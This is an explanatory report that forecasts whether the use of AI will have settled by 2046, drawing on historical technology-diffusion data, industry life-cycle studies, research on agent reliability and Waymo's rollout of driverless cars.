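# Will the use of AI settle within twenty years or keep changing fast?

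## What it would mean for AI deployment to settle

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks, such as writing, translating and programming, that would otherwise need human judgement. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, businesses have added AI to products and services such as search engines, office programs and customer service. Employers have tried out ways of working with it, and legislators have begun to write rules for it. Important technologies tend to go through a period of rapid change like this and then settle. Will the use of AI have settled by December 2046, twenty years after December 2026, or will people still be changing how they use it about as fast as in the first years? A forecast first needs a definition of "settled".

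### Deployment, diffusion and a settled form

Deployment means making an AI capability available in a product or service. Diffusion is the technology's spread through a society, including how many people use it, how much and for what. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that talk of rapid adoption often confuses the two. One of their examples, from 2025, is OpenAI's "thinking" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Almost a year after OpenAI deployed these models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. Use then rose sharply with GPT-5, which chose the model for the user.

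A general-purpose technology is one that spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. The term goes back to Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), whose *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* gave the steam engine and the electric motor as likely past cases and computers as a current one. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, place AI in the same class. They cite an estimate that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80 percent of US workers, though it doesn't measure how much those tasks have changed so far. The use of AI might keep changing if AI fits this definition, because users have reasons to alter what they do with a technology as long as it improves.

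General-purpose technologies do settle, though, as household mains electricity shows. An American who moves house expects sockets of the same shape at roughly the same voltage, a meter, a regular bill, and wiring that follows a standard code. Nearly every home has a connection, so the number of connected homes grows only about as fast as the number of homes. The way households get their electricity stays the same even as utilities replace coal plants with solar farms and families buy new appliances.

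AI deployment has settled when the main products, the amount of use, the organisation of work and the rules change only slowly. This state need not be good. Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it have become obvious.

### A test for 2046

The four parts of that definition can settle at different times. The product is the form in which most people use AI. Chat windows, assistants inside other software, and agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) now compete for that role. The amount of use includes breadth (the share of people or firms that use AI at all) and depth (how much of their activity depends on it). The organisation of work covers who does which job and who checks it. The rules include statutes, liability and professional codes.

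People can adopt a new technology while the workplaces and laws around it stay the same. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) recounts that around 1900, textile mills in New England bought electric motors but kept the old factory, using the motors to turn the same shafts that steam had turned. In medicine today, malpractice law can likewise stay the same while doctors use AI more.

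Jovanovic and Rousseau also supply a precedent for dating the end of such a period, at least for the amount of use. They start a technology's era when it reaches 1 percent diffusion in the median industry, and end it when the diffusion curve flattens. By this rule, the American electricity era ran from 1894 to about 1929, while the information technology era began in 1971 and had not ended when they wrote. The test below extends their idea to product, work and rules. Its thresholds are new to this report, but a forecaster in 2046 could check them with ordinary surveys and a law library.

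| What may settle | Settled in 2046 if |
|---|---|
| Product | Most users meet AI in the same main form as in 2041 |
| Amount of use | The share of adults using AI, the share of firms using it and the share of working hours that involve it have each moved by less than two percentage points a year since 2041 |
| Organisation of work | In each year since 2041, fewer than one firm in twenty has redrawn jobs or procedures because of AI |
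| Rules | Since 2041 neither the United States, the European Union nor China has replaced its main legislation on AI or passed its first |

Computer use at work can test the two-point threshold. Esposito and Zhang quote US Census figures for the share of workers who used a computer at work: 25 percent in 1984, 37 percent in 1989, 46 percent in 1993 and 56 percent in 2003. The share rose by more than two points a year up to 1993 and by about one point a year afterwards. Judged by the number of users alone, office computing would have counted as settled between 1993 and 2003, when the internet reached office desks. This is why it matters to ask about the product and the work too, and to measure hours of use as well as the number of users. A rise of 1.5 points a year would also count as settled, even though it adds 30 points over two decades. Anyone who regards that as real change will want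 a stricter threshold.

AI use could fail the test for settling even if it were no longer changing "as fast as in the first years". One measure of the early pace is the share of employed Americans using generative AI for their jobs, which rose by about six percentage points a year between mid-2024 and mid-2026, according to figures Esposito and Zhang report. If that share were rising by three or four points a year in 2046, change would have slowed without AI use settling. If nearly everybody uses AI by then, the share cannot rise much whatever else is happening, so the answer would have to come from the other measures.

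AI in December 2026 is nowhere near passing this test, because its abilities are still growing fast. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, cites an estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. A year later, in "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to ...", METR (November 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours. The newer figure is based on a different and harder set of tasks, so the two are not directly comparable, but the trend is clearly upward.

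The ways people work with AI change as the models change. Sarma and colleagues had language models write most of the first draft of their report in late 2025. They doubt that anyone could repeat the procedure exactly, or should want to, because newer models had already replaced the ones they used. The rules for AI are also new. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that most schemes for managing AI risk were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into law.

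In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) writes that AI is "still a rounding error in everyday life". Lambert had just taken a few weeks off for a wedding in New England, during which it would have been very easy not to think about AI at all.

### Why slow and unsettled are different things

How fast AI deployment changes is a separate question from whether it has settled by a given date. In a related example from Sarma and colleagues, a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because one is forecasting a capability and the other its consequences. It helps to distinguish four outcomes for 2046.

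AI use might change very fast and then settle. In what Sarma and colleagues call rapid diffusion, highly capable systems would adapt themselves to each organisation and solve the practical problems that hold back today's AI. The best-known advocates of fast change are the members of the AI Futures Project, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Their *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* puts the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes the next ones better, two to ten years away. A quick transition in the 2030s could leave a stable world by 2046, but a fast transition would not by itself make the world stable. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by both camps from November 2025, includes superintelligence and Dyson swarms (fleets of solar collectors around a star) among the possibilities on the fast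 side, neither of which suggests that change would slow. Stability would require some limit on further improvement, or a public that no longer wants its arrangements disturbed.

Use might also settle early because AI stops improving. Bengio and colleagues think progress could plausibly slow or level off before 2030 for lack of data or energy. Sarma and colleagues add tighter credit, public backlash and regulation to the possible causes, and point out that AI research has been through "winters" before. In a milder version, models keep improving in the laboratory, but most people find the AI they already have good enough. Use would not settle at once in either case. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that no one could know how that year's capabilities alone would affect society over the next three to five years. A plateau would lead to settled use by 2046 only if improvement stopped early enough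 for the rest of the world to catch up by then.

The use of AI could also keep changing for decades because adoption is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor are the chief advocates of this view. Their original essay, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, put the big economic effects of AI decades away because people, firms and institutions adapt slowly. Their argument does not depend on AI progress stalling. In July, Narayanan still held this view in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. In November, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel described the adoption of generative AI as so normal that it was boring, in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026). On this path, hospitals and courts would still be working AI into their procedures in 2046, perhaps with tools that had been on sale for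 years.

Finally, change might last because AI keeps improving. People could adopt each new system promptly and still never finish, because the next one would unsettle the product, the jobs around it and the law. Lambert's essay partly reflects this idea, describing a "compounding revolution" less than five years old that could take a century, although Lambert also stresses how much inertia society now has.

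The age of newly adopted tools would help distinguish these last two outcomes, but the number of users would not. If firms in 2046 are introducing systems released in the mid-2030s, AI use is still changing because adoption is slow, whereas if the systems are a year old, the cause is continuing improvement in AI.

The two camps agree in their joint statement that AI will spread fairly gradually until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything humans can, faster and cheaper. They also agree that if such systems came into use within a decade, nothing about the result would be normal. They disagree largely about when and how that could happen. The three *AI 2027* authors who signed the statement gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, all well before 2046. Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another fifty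 years.

A large survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues summarise, shows a similar split. In 2023 the median respondent gave even odds of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but put the full automation of labour at 2116. Different phrasings of the same question can move such answers by ten or fifteen years, so wording explains some of the 69-year gap, but probably not all of it. Many of the researchers seem to have expected a long delay between AI gaining an ability and the economy making use of it.

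### Where to start the clock

Estimates of how fast AI is spreading, and of how long it has left to settle if it follows earlier technologies, depend on the start date. The count could start in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest and set off the present wave of research, in 2017, when the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared, or in November 2022, when ChatGPT brought AI to the general public.

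Esposito and Zhang date generative AI from OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-2 in February 2019. They treat GPT-2 as the first usable product of its kind, comparable to the first mass-market personal computers in 1977 and the commercial internet in 1995. Measured from these dates, generative AI reached American workers about as quickly as the internet did and much more quickly than the PC. A study that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute starts instead from the first mass-market product, which for generative AI is ChatGPT, released 3.7 years after GPT-2. By that measure, 40 percent of US adults had adopted generative AI within two years, compared with 20 percent within three years for the PC. GPT-2 is a debatable starting point because OpenAI released it as a research model, and probably few offices used it.

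The choice also changes what the history of electricity implies for 2046. The last column below counts the same number of years forward from 1894, which Jovanovic and Rousseau use as the start of the electricity era.

| Starting event | AI's approximate age in December 2026 | Age in December 2046 | Electricity at that age |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 14 years | 34 years | 1928 |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 29 years | 1923 |
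| GPT-2, 2019 | 8 years | 28 years | 1922 |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 4 years | 24 years | 1918 |

A fair comparison starts both technologies from the same kind of event. Jovanovic and Rousseau don't start from Edison's light bulb of 1879 or the Pearl Street power station of 1882 because industry had barely taken up electricity by then. AlexNet, in 2012, is too early for AI for the same reason. The closest match for their 1 percent mark is probably the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 or shortly after, since Esposito and Zhang report that 3.7 percent of US employers were using AI to produce goods or services in September 2023. November 2022 is therefore the better start for a question about deployment. Counted from then, December 2046 corresponds to 1918, near the end of the two decades in which American factories electrified fastest. Counted from AlexNet, it would correspond to 1928, a year before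 the curve went flat.

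## How long earlier technologies took to spread and settle

Electricity is a single case, and its 35 years may have been unusually long or short. A forecast is safer if it starts from a base rate, how often something happened across many comparable cases. Economists have collected histories of dozens and sometimes hundreds of technologies. Some of these collections track how quickly people adopted a technology, others when it reached each country or how many firms made it.

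### The S-curve

Adoption usually follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up, then slowing again as it nears a ceiling. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches fitted such a curve to the share of corn land in the American Midwest planted with hybrid seed. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo describe two kinds of explanation for the shape in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a study for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO). Adoption may spread like an epidemic, because people learn from those who already have the technology. Or potential users may differ in size, skills and other ways, so the technology starts to pay for some long before it does for others.

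The usual formula for the curve is the logistic function:

Y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − m)))

Here Y(t) is the share of potential users who have adopted the technology by year t, and e is about 2.718. K is the ceiling, the share who will ever adopt. The year m is the midpoint, when adoption has reached half the ceiling and is growing fastest. The number b sets how steep the curve is. Since b is hard to picture, Grübler, in *Time for a Change*, converts it into the years a technology takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling, about 4.4 divided by b.

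If everybody eventually adopts a technology, and the share of people using it takes 20 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent, that share grows by 5.5 percentage points a year at the midpoint. Growth drops below two points a year, the threshold in the test for 2046, as the share reaches 90 percent. If the rise takes more than 55 years, growth never reaches two points a year, so the technology would count as settled even halfway through its spread.

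Grübler gathered 265 cases of diffusion in the United States, including social changes such as the spread of literacy. Diffusion took 41 years on average, with a standard deviation of 42 years, and most commonly took between 15 and 30 years. In a set of 117 cases that Grübler and colleagues had studied themselves, the average was 57.5 years.

These figures give a first rough forecast. On a logistic curve, going from 1 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes about one and a half times as long as going from 10 to 90. If AI use was at 1 percent of its ceiling when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and the climb from 10 to 90 percent takes 15 to 30 years, it would reach 90 percent between 2046 and 2069. With the average climb of 41 years, it would get there in about 2086. But AI seems to be spreading faster than that average. The share of American workers using generative AI has been rising by about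 six points a year, and a logistic curve never rises that fast if its climb from 10 to 90 percent takes longer than about 18 years. The number of users could therefore be close to its ceiling by 2046, at least in the United States.

A logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling, is a natural fit for the share of people who have adopted a technology, because that share cannot pass 100 percent. It is less suited to forecasting how much people use the technology, since a household that already has electricity can use more of it every year. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) assembled data on about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries and found that technologies do not follow a logistic path once the figures include how intensively people use them.

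By Grübler's measure, cars took only twelve years to go from 10 to 90 percent in replacing horses on American roads, and the replacement was complete in the 1930s. But the number of cars kept growing for decades because people found new uses for them, such as commuting from suburbs that cars had helped to create. AI could likewise finish replacing older ways of drafting a letter and then spread to tasks that nobody does today.

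### Arrival in a country

The adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates this lag for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and finds an average of 45 years.

They inferred when each technology arrived in a country from the way its use grew afterwards, rather than looking up the first steamship or telephone there. In their model, firms adopt a technology as a series of improved versions. The first few versions add a lot to output and later ones add less, so growth is rapid at first and then slows. If growth is slowing more sharply in one country than in another at the same date, the first country probably started later. They took the general shape of the curve from American data, allowed for each country's income, and then found the starting date that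 fit best.

Comin and Hobijn (2008), in an earlier draft of *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimate that steam and motor merchant ships arrived in the United States in 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent, in Argentina in 1868, in Japan in 1901 and in Nigeria in 1959. Their method put the arrival more than ten years before the invention in nearly a third of the 1,278 pairs of country and technology, and they discarded those estimates. The remaining lags between invention and arrival had an average of 47 years but a median of 35, because a few old technologies took very long to spread. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries, whereas personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years.

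Later work with the same approach gives similar averages. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) reports an average lag of 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries. Fink and colleagues added mobile networks, solar and wind power, and electric cars, and got an average of 41 years for 31 technologies in 139 countries. They also report that the lag fell from 50 years for pre-1950 technologies to 15 years for post-2000 ones.

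Only two technologies in the study's results date from after 2000, the 3G and 4G mobile networks. Their average lags were seven and two years, but the data count people who live within range of a signal, whether or not they use it. The 15-year figure is closer to the average for all the technologies in the study that date from 1950 or later, which works out at about 17 years. That average includes some long lags, such as 56 years for solar power, counted from the first silicon cell at Bell Labs in 1954, and 37 years for electric cars, counted from a General Motors prototype of 1973.

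The use of a technology can also keep changing long after it arrives. The average lag for the personal computer is 14 years from 1973, so it typically arrived in about 1987, before the internet had reached most offices. For AI the lag might be close to zero, since a company can open a chatbot to most of the world on the same day, but that would be little help in predicting whether its use will have settled by 2046. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted only about 53 percent as intensively as advanced economies do. The gap has closed for mobile networks, but among inventions from before 1990 it was wider for the newer ones. If AI follows the pattern of those older inventions, people in much of the world could still come to use it far more intensively after almost everyone has access.

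Public institutions have sometimes spread slowly too. Grübler notes that England introduced the postage stamp in 1840 and that a sample of 37 other states took close to fifty years to follow. Compulsory schooling took eighty years, from 1847 to 1927, to spread from the first American state to the last. The three jurisdictions in the test for 2046 could therefore have settled AI laws while many other countries are still writing theirs.

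### The life cycle of a product

Another way to judge when a technology has settled is to count the firms that make it. In 1982, the economists Michael Gort and Steven Klepper published a study of 46 new products that divided the history of a typical market into five stages. Gort and Konakayama (1978), in *A Model of Diffusion in the Production of an Innovation*, had already summarised the scheme. At first, the original makers have no competitors. Rivals then enter in large numbers, until the number of firms levels off. In the fourth stage, the shakeout, more firms leave than enter. Finally, the market matures and the number of firms stays roughly steady until "some new fundamental disturbance" upsets it.

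Gort and Klepper attribute the pattern to where new knowledge comes from. Agarwal and Gort (1996) explain in *The Evolution of Markets and Entry, Exit and Survival of Firms* that early inventions are often fundamental, and that many come from people outside the industry, who can use them to enter it. Later inventions tend to be refinements that grow out of a firm's own experience and are hard for others to copy, so newcomers stay away and weaker firms fail.

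In *Evolutionary trends of industry variables* (1998), Agarwal followed 33 products on the American market, from phonograph records (1908) to video cassette recorders (1974), and counted the makers of each in a trade directory, the *Thomas Register of American Manufacturers*, for each year up to 1991. The number of makers of antibiotics, which went on sale in 1948, peaked after 20 years. The peak came after 5 years for electric shavers and after 53 years for gyroscopes and outboard motors. Seven products showed no peak. One of them, the video recorder, had been on sale for only 17 years by 1991, but the other six had been on sale for 37 to 79 years.

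The table shows how many of Agarwal's products had reached their peak number of firms by each of AI's two possible ages in 2046, and by age 20 for comparison. The shakeout begins at that peak and lasted about 17 years on average in the 25 markets that Agarwal and Gort studied, so the last column adds 17 years to each product's peak. This adjustment is rough because shakeouts vary in length and some markets skipped part of the cycle.

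| Product's age | When AI reaches that age | Number of firms had peaked | Patents had peaked | Shakeout over, if of average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 2042, counted from ChatGPT | 10 of 33 | 10 of 31 | 0 of 33 |
| 24 years | 2046, counted from ChatGPT | 13 of 33 | 10 of 31 | 1 of 33 |
| 34 years | 2046, counted from AlexNet | 20 of 33 | 16 of 31 | 7 of 33 |

Counting from the better starting date, about 40 percent of these products had reached their peak number of firms by the age AI will be in 2046, but only the electric shaver had finished its shakeout. Counting from AlexNet, about 60 percent had reached their peak and about 20 percent had finished their shakeout.

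### Why a peak in firms can mislead

Products keep changing during a shakeout, when the number of firms making them falls. Agarwal and Gort note that technical change tends to peak twice, once while many firms are entering the market and again while firms are leaving. In Agarwal's data, patents peaked while the number of firms was falling for 11 of the 20 high-technology products. The number of companies making nuclear reactors peaked after 11 years, but patents on reactors peaked after 33.

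Prices and sales volumes give better evidence that markets calm down. Agarwal had figures on both for 17 of the products. In the first year, prices fell by almost 10 percent on average and volumes grew by almost 28 percent. Thirty years later, prices were falling by less than 1 percent a year and volumes were growing by less than 5 percent, although sales growing at 5 percent a year still double in about 14 years.

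AI might have an early shakeout, a period when many firms leave the industry. Jovanovic and Tse (2006), in *Creative Destruction in Industries*, found that shakeouts came sooner in industries where prices fell faster, which they take as a sign of rapid technical progress, though they had price data for only eight products. In their explanation, a firm keeps a machine until the price of the machine's output falls too low to cover its upkeep. The firm must then either buy a new machine or leave, and many firms that started together face this choice at the same time. Faster progress makes machines obsolete sooner, so the shakeout comes earlier.

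In the same model, more waves of replacement follow the first, each smaller than the last, and these too come more often when progress is fast. An early shakeout among AI companies would therefore be weak evidence that the technology was settling. The first drop in the number of firms may also not be the main shakeout. *Abandoning Innovation in Emerging Industries* describes a "mini shakeout" in young industries, after which the number of firms climbs again to a later, final peak.

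Agarwal's products are also much narrower than AI. A freezer does one thing, and a household can plug it in without changing much else. Grübler expects diffusion to take longer for bigger systems and for changes that involve families of technologies and the institutions around them. American canals took 31 years to grow from 10 to 90 percent of their greatest length, railways took 55 and surfaced roads took 64. The shift of American workers from farms to factories and then to services took about two hundred years. An AI tool that writes up doctors' notes might settle as quickly as the freezer did, while hospitals were still working out how to use AI more broadly.

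Agarwal left out computers, nylon and some other products because the directory did not list them consistently or because their definitions had changed too much. Computers would have been the best comparison for AI. If they were left out because their definition had changed too much, the sample excludes a product because it did not settle, and the base rates above are too high.

These studies also leave out failures. Agarwal dropped DDT and cryogenic tanks because manufacturers had stopped making them, and Fink and colleagues chose technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. Most inventions are never widely adopted. Grübler mentions the sparks from wood-burning locomotives, which set fire to forests and towns in nineteenth-century America. Inventors registered more than a thousand patents on devices to catch the sparks, but none solved the problem, which lasted until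 diesel and electric engines replaced steam.

Research on brands shows how much leaving out failures can distort findings. *Pioneer Advantage* traced about 500 brands in 50 product categories, including brands that no longer existed, and found that almost half of market pioneers had failed. The pioneers' average market share was also much lower than earlier studies had suggested. Missing failures are a smaller worry for AI as a whole, since hundreds of millions of people already use it. They matter more for particular forms of AI, such as agents, which might still fail.

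### Whether diffusion is speeding up

Most of these products are old, and AI may move faster. Comin and Hobijn found in a draft paper that the lag between a technology's invention and its adoption by countries shrank by 4.3 years with each decade later that it was invented. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers. They add that the trend "cannot go on forever", and the lag can hardly fall below zero.

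The data probably overstate how much adoption lags have shortened. 4G dates from 2009, so figures that stop in 2023 cannot show a lag of more than 14 years. The 4G average therefore leaves out countries that will take longer, while the steamship average includes countries that took more than a century.

The evidence that competitors now arrive sooner is firmer. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured the time between the launch of a product and the entry of rival makers for 46 major innovations. That time fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986. ChatGPT had serious rivals within months. In the 25 markets of Agarwal and Gort's earlier study, the opening stage with few makers lasted almost ten years on average. If AI skipped that stage, then in 2046, 24 years after ChatGPT's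 launch, it will be about as far along as an ordinary product is after 34 years. The last row of the table is then the better guide, even when the count starts from ChatGPT. On that basis, the number of AI firms will more likely than not have peaked by 2046, but the odds are about four to one against the shakeout being over.

It is more doubtful that buyers have become quicker to adopt new products. *New Product Diffusion Acceleration* examined 31 electrical household goods in the United States between 1923 and 1996. A product that reached 5 percent of households in 1946 took an estimated 13.8 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its maximum adoption, compared with 6.9 years for one that reached 5 percent in 1980. But the trend disappeared once the analysis accounted for rising purchasing power, unemployment, population changes and the type of product. Expensive goods spread at a different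 pace from cheap ones, and goods with several competing standards, such as video recorders and personal computers, spread quickly and happened to come late in the period.

The falling adoption lags are consistent with this result, because the lags measure how long a technology takes to reach a country, while the household study measures how fast it spreads after the first few buyers. The lags also shrink when Comin and Hobijn's method accounts for income. It seems likely that technologies now reach new places sooner, but that people with the same income adopt the same kind of product about as fast as their grandparents would have.

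The explanation for the speed-up matters less for AI than it might seem, because people in 2046 will probably be at least as rich as those of 1980, and a chatbot costs little and runs on a phone they already own. A climb of about seven years would not be surprising. The household study does rule out treating the speed-up as a law of history that will make every later technology spread faster still. It does not cover offices and hospitals, which have to do more than buy the product.

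Grübler doubts that individual technologies now spread faster than earlier ones did, other things being equal. Yet the average rate of change across the American cases has tended to rise since 1800, with long swings up and down. Grübler suggests this may be because many more technologies are now spreading at once, although the sample also contains more cases from recent times. Something similar could happen within AI. If it keeps leading to new products, people could still be changing how they use AI in 2046, even if use of each product settles within twenty years of its launch.

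## The steps between a new capability and routine use

Developers first have to turn a new AI capability into a product people can use, and after the launch, people and organisations have to change their habits to use it. These steps are why Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's large effects are decades away. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that the argument would apply even if researchers could speed up progress in AI methods without limit.

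### Four stages

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from the laboratory to routine use into four stages. The examples and measures in the table come from Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, the slides for a talk based on the essay.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Example | How to measure progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Ideas, data and computing power | A model with a new capability | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) |
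| Products | A capable model | An application for a particular job | A code editor with AI built in | Trials of whether people work better with it |
| Early adoption | A usable product | People with new habits | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Many individual users | New procedures, business models and laws | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics |

A different obstacle slows each stage. New methods come slowly when researchers crowd around popular ideas, as when they neglected neural networks for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Johan Chu and James Evans's study of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers, as AI research now does. But this is probably the weakest obstacle at present, given how fast the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR,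 has grown.

Products take time to develop because passing a test is different from doing a job. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 percent of people taking the American bar exam, but much of lawyers' important work, such as preparing a court filing, has no single right answer to test a model against. Developers also have to build ordinary software around the model, which can take about a million lines of code for a social media recommendation system. Some products take almost no development, such as translation apps, which language models have made fairly trivial to build.

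Early adoption can go only as fast as people learn a product's uses and risks. In August 2024, generative AI accounted for at most 3.5 percent of American working hours, although many adults already used it. AI companies have begun to help their customers learn. Narayanan and Kapoor mention in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that OpenAI has sent engineers to work with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on personalised advice about pesticides.

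Adaptation is slower still because many people have to change together, as when factory owners redesigned their buildings around electric power. AI also tends to speed up parts of the work that earlier software had already made fast, and which were not causing the delay. In law, competition can cancel the gains, since each side in a dispute can use AI to produce more for the other to answer. Radiology has outlasted a forecast of its end. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan's slides include projections that radiology will grow for decades, although nobody seems to have identified a skill at which radiologists still beat AI.

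Suppose, for illustration, that a new use of AI needs two years of research, three years of product development, five years of early adoption and fifteen years of adaptation, or 25 years in all. If AI did the research instantly, the total would fall only to 23 years. Halving the adaptation time would save seven and a half years. Faster progress in models would therefore bring routine use much sooner only if it also shortened the later stages, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it mostly does not.

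They also think slow adoption delays improvements to the products themselves. Developers need to see a product in real use to learn what to fix, and much of what an organisation knows is not written down. Some of this learning has to happen separately in each industry, or even each firm, and privacy rules can prevent firms from pooling what they learn.

The organisation of work could count as settled in 2046 even if firms were still adapting to AI, as long as fewer than one firm in twenty redrew its jobs each year. If every firm does so once because of AI, and these changes are spread evenly over 40 years, one firm in forty makes them each year, which is below the threshold. If the same changes take 15 years, one firm in fifteen makes them each year, and work would not count as settled until they were over. Slow adaptation would leave work unsettled in 2046 only if many firms happened to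 reorganise in the 2040s, or if each firm had to do so repeatedly.

### Capability and reliability

Many products stall because a model can do a task but cannot do it dependably. An agent that closes a company's monthly accounts may take dozens of steps, and one mistake can spoil the result. Suppose the agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, its errors are independent of one another, and it never repairs them. Its chance of completing a 50-step task is then:

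0.99^50 ≈ 0.605

An agent that makes an error in one step out of 100 therefore fails at about two tasks in five. To complete 99 percent of such tasks, it would need to make no more than one error in about 5,000 steps.

The same reasoning applies to METR's time horizons, which are based on a success rate of only 50 percent. If errors are equally likely at every moment of a task, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 23 minutes or less. This estimate is rough and probably pessimistic, because agents can notice and correct some of their errors.

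Kapoor and Narayanan have studied the gap with colleagues at Princeton. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires agents to browse the web and handle files, and 26 from τ-bench, in which agents change bookings and issue refunds for simulated airline customers. They excluded another 24 airline tasks that contained errors. They ran each task five times, and also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made the agents' tools fail at random.

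Repeating the tasks let them measure consistency, which an accuracy score does not capture. For each task they took p, the share of runs in which the agent succeeded, calculated (2p − 1)², and averaged the result over all tasks. Two agents could both score 60 percent but differ in consistency. An agent that always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the rest has a consistency of 1, while one that solves every task in three runs out of five has a consistency of 0.04. A company could give the first agent just the tasks it can do, but would have to check everything the second one did.

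Over 24 months of new models, accuracy rose substantially but reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA. Agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers merely rephrased the instructions. Newer models' confidence matched their overall accuracy more closely, but on GAIA it was not noticeably better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task.

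This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, though two benchmarks cover few of the tasks that agents do at work, and the researchers tried only one software set-up on each. Developers have since released successors to the newest models tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The study also found faster progress in some areas than in others. The most recent models broke the airline's rules much less often than older ones, and Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately trained for this. If so, consistency might also improve quickly once developers train for it.

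How much reliability an AI system needs depends on whether somebody checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time can be a useful assistant but may be unacceptable when it works unsupervised. This helps explain why programmers, who can review and test the code AI writes, took it up so early. Work could also stay unsettled for a long time if reliability rises slowly, because employers would be able to stop checking one kind of task after another and might change somebody's job each time.

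### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have been through more of these stages than most uses of AI. In the 1980s, engineers at Carnegie Mellon University and at the Bundeswehr University in Munich built vans that could steer themselves. In 2004 the American defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert, and none got further than eight miles. Five vehicles finished the next race, in 2005. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009.

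It took another decade to turn these methods into a product. Each improvement let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for further improvements. The game-playing program AlphaZero went through a similar cycle in a few hours by playing against itself. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the cycle took more than twenty years for cars because developers could not safely put an unproven car on many more roads at once. A 2025 article on their argument in the magazine Prospect also pointed to the many unusual situations that arise on the road.

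Waymo launched a paid service around Phoenix in 2018 and opened driverless rides to the public there in 2020. Some of its rivals did not last. Uber sold its self-driving unit, which was notorious for its lax safety culture, and Cruise lost its California permit to carry passengers without a driver in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety largely explains which companies succeeded, and that the threat of losing a licence helped keep companies careful.

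By September 2026 Waymo was operating in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) counts 13 metropolitan areas and gives Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet in each. The estimates total at least 3,600 cars, including more than 1,200 in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles. In October, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could now hail a ride. Later that month it added almost 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

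California publishes ride counts, and *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, its busiest month so far. That is about 51,000 rides a day, but only one ride that month for every 26 of the state's roughly 39 million residents. Waymo's cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger.

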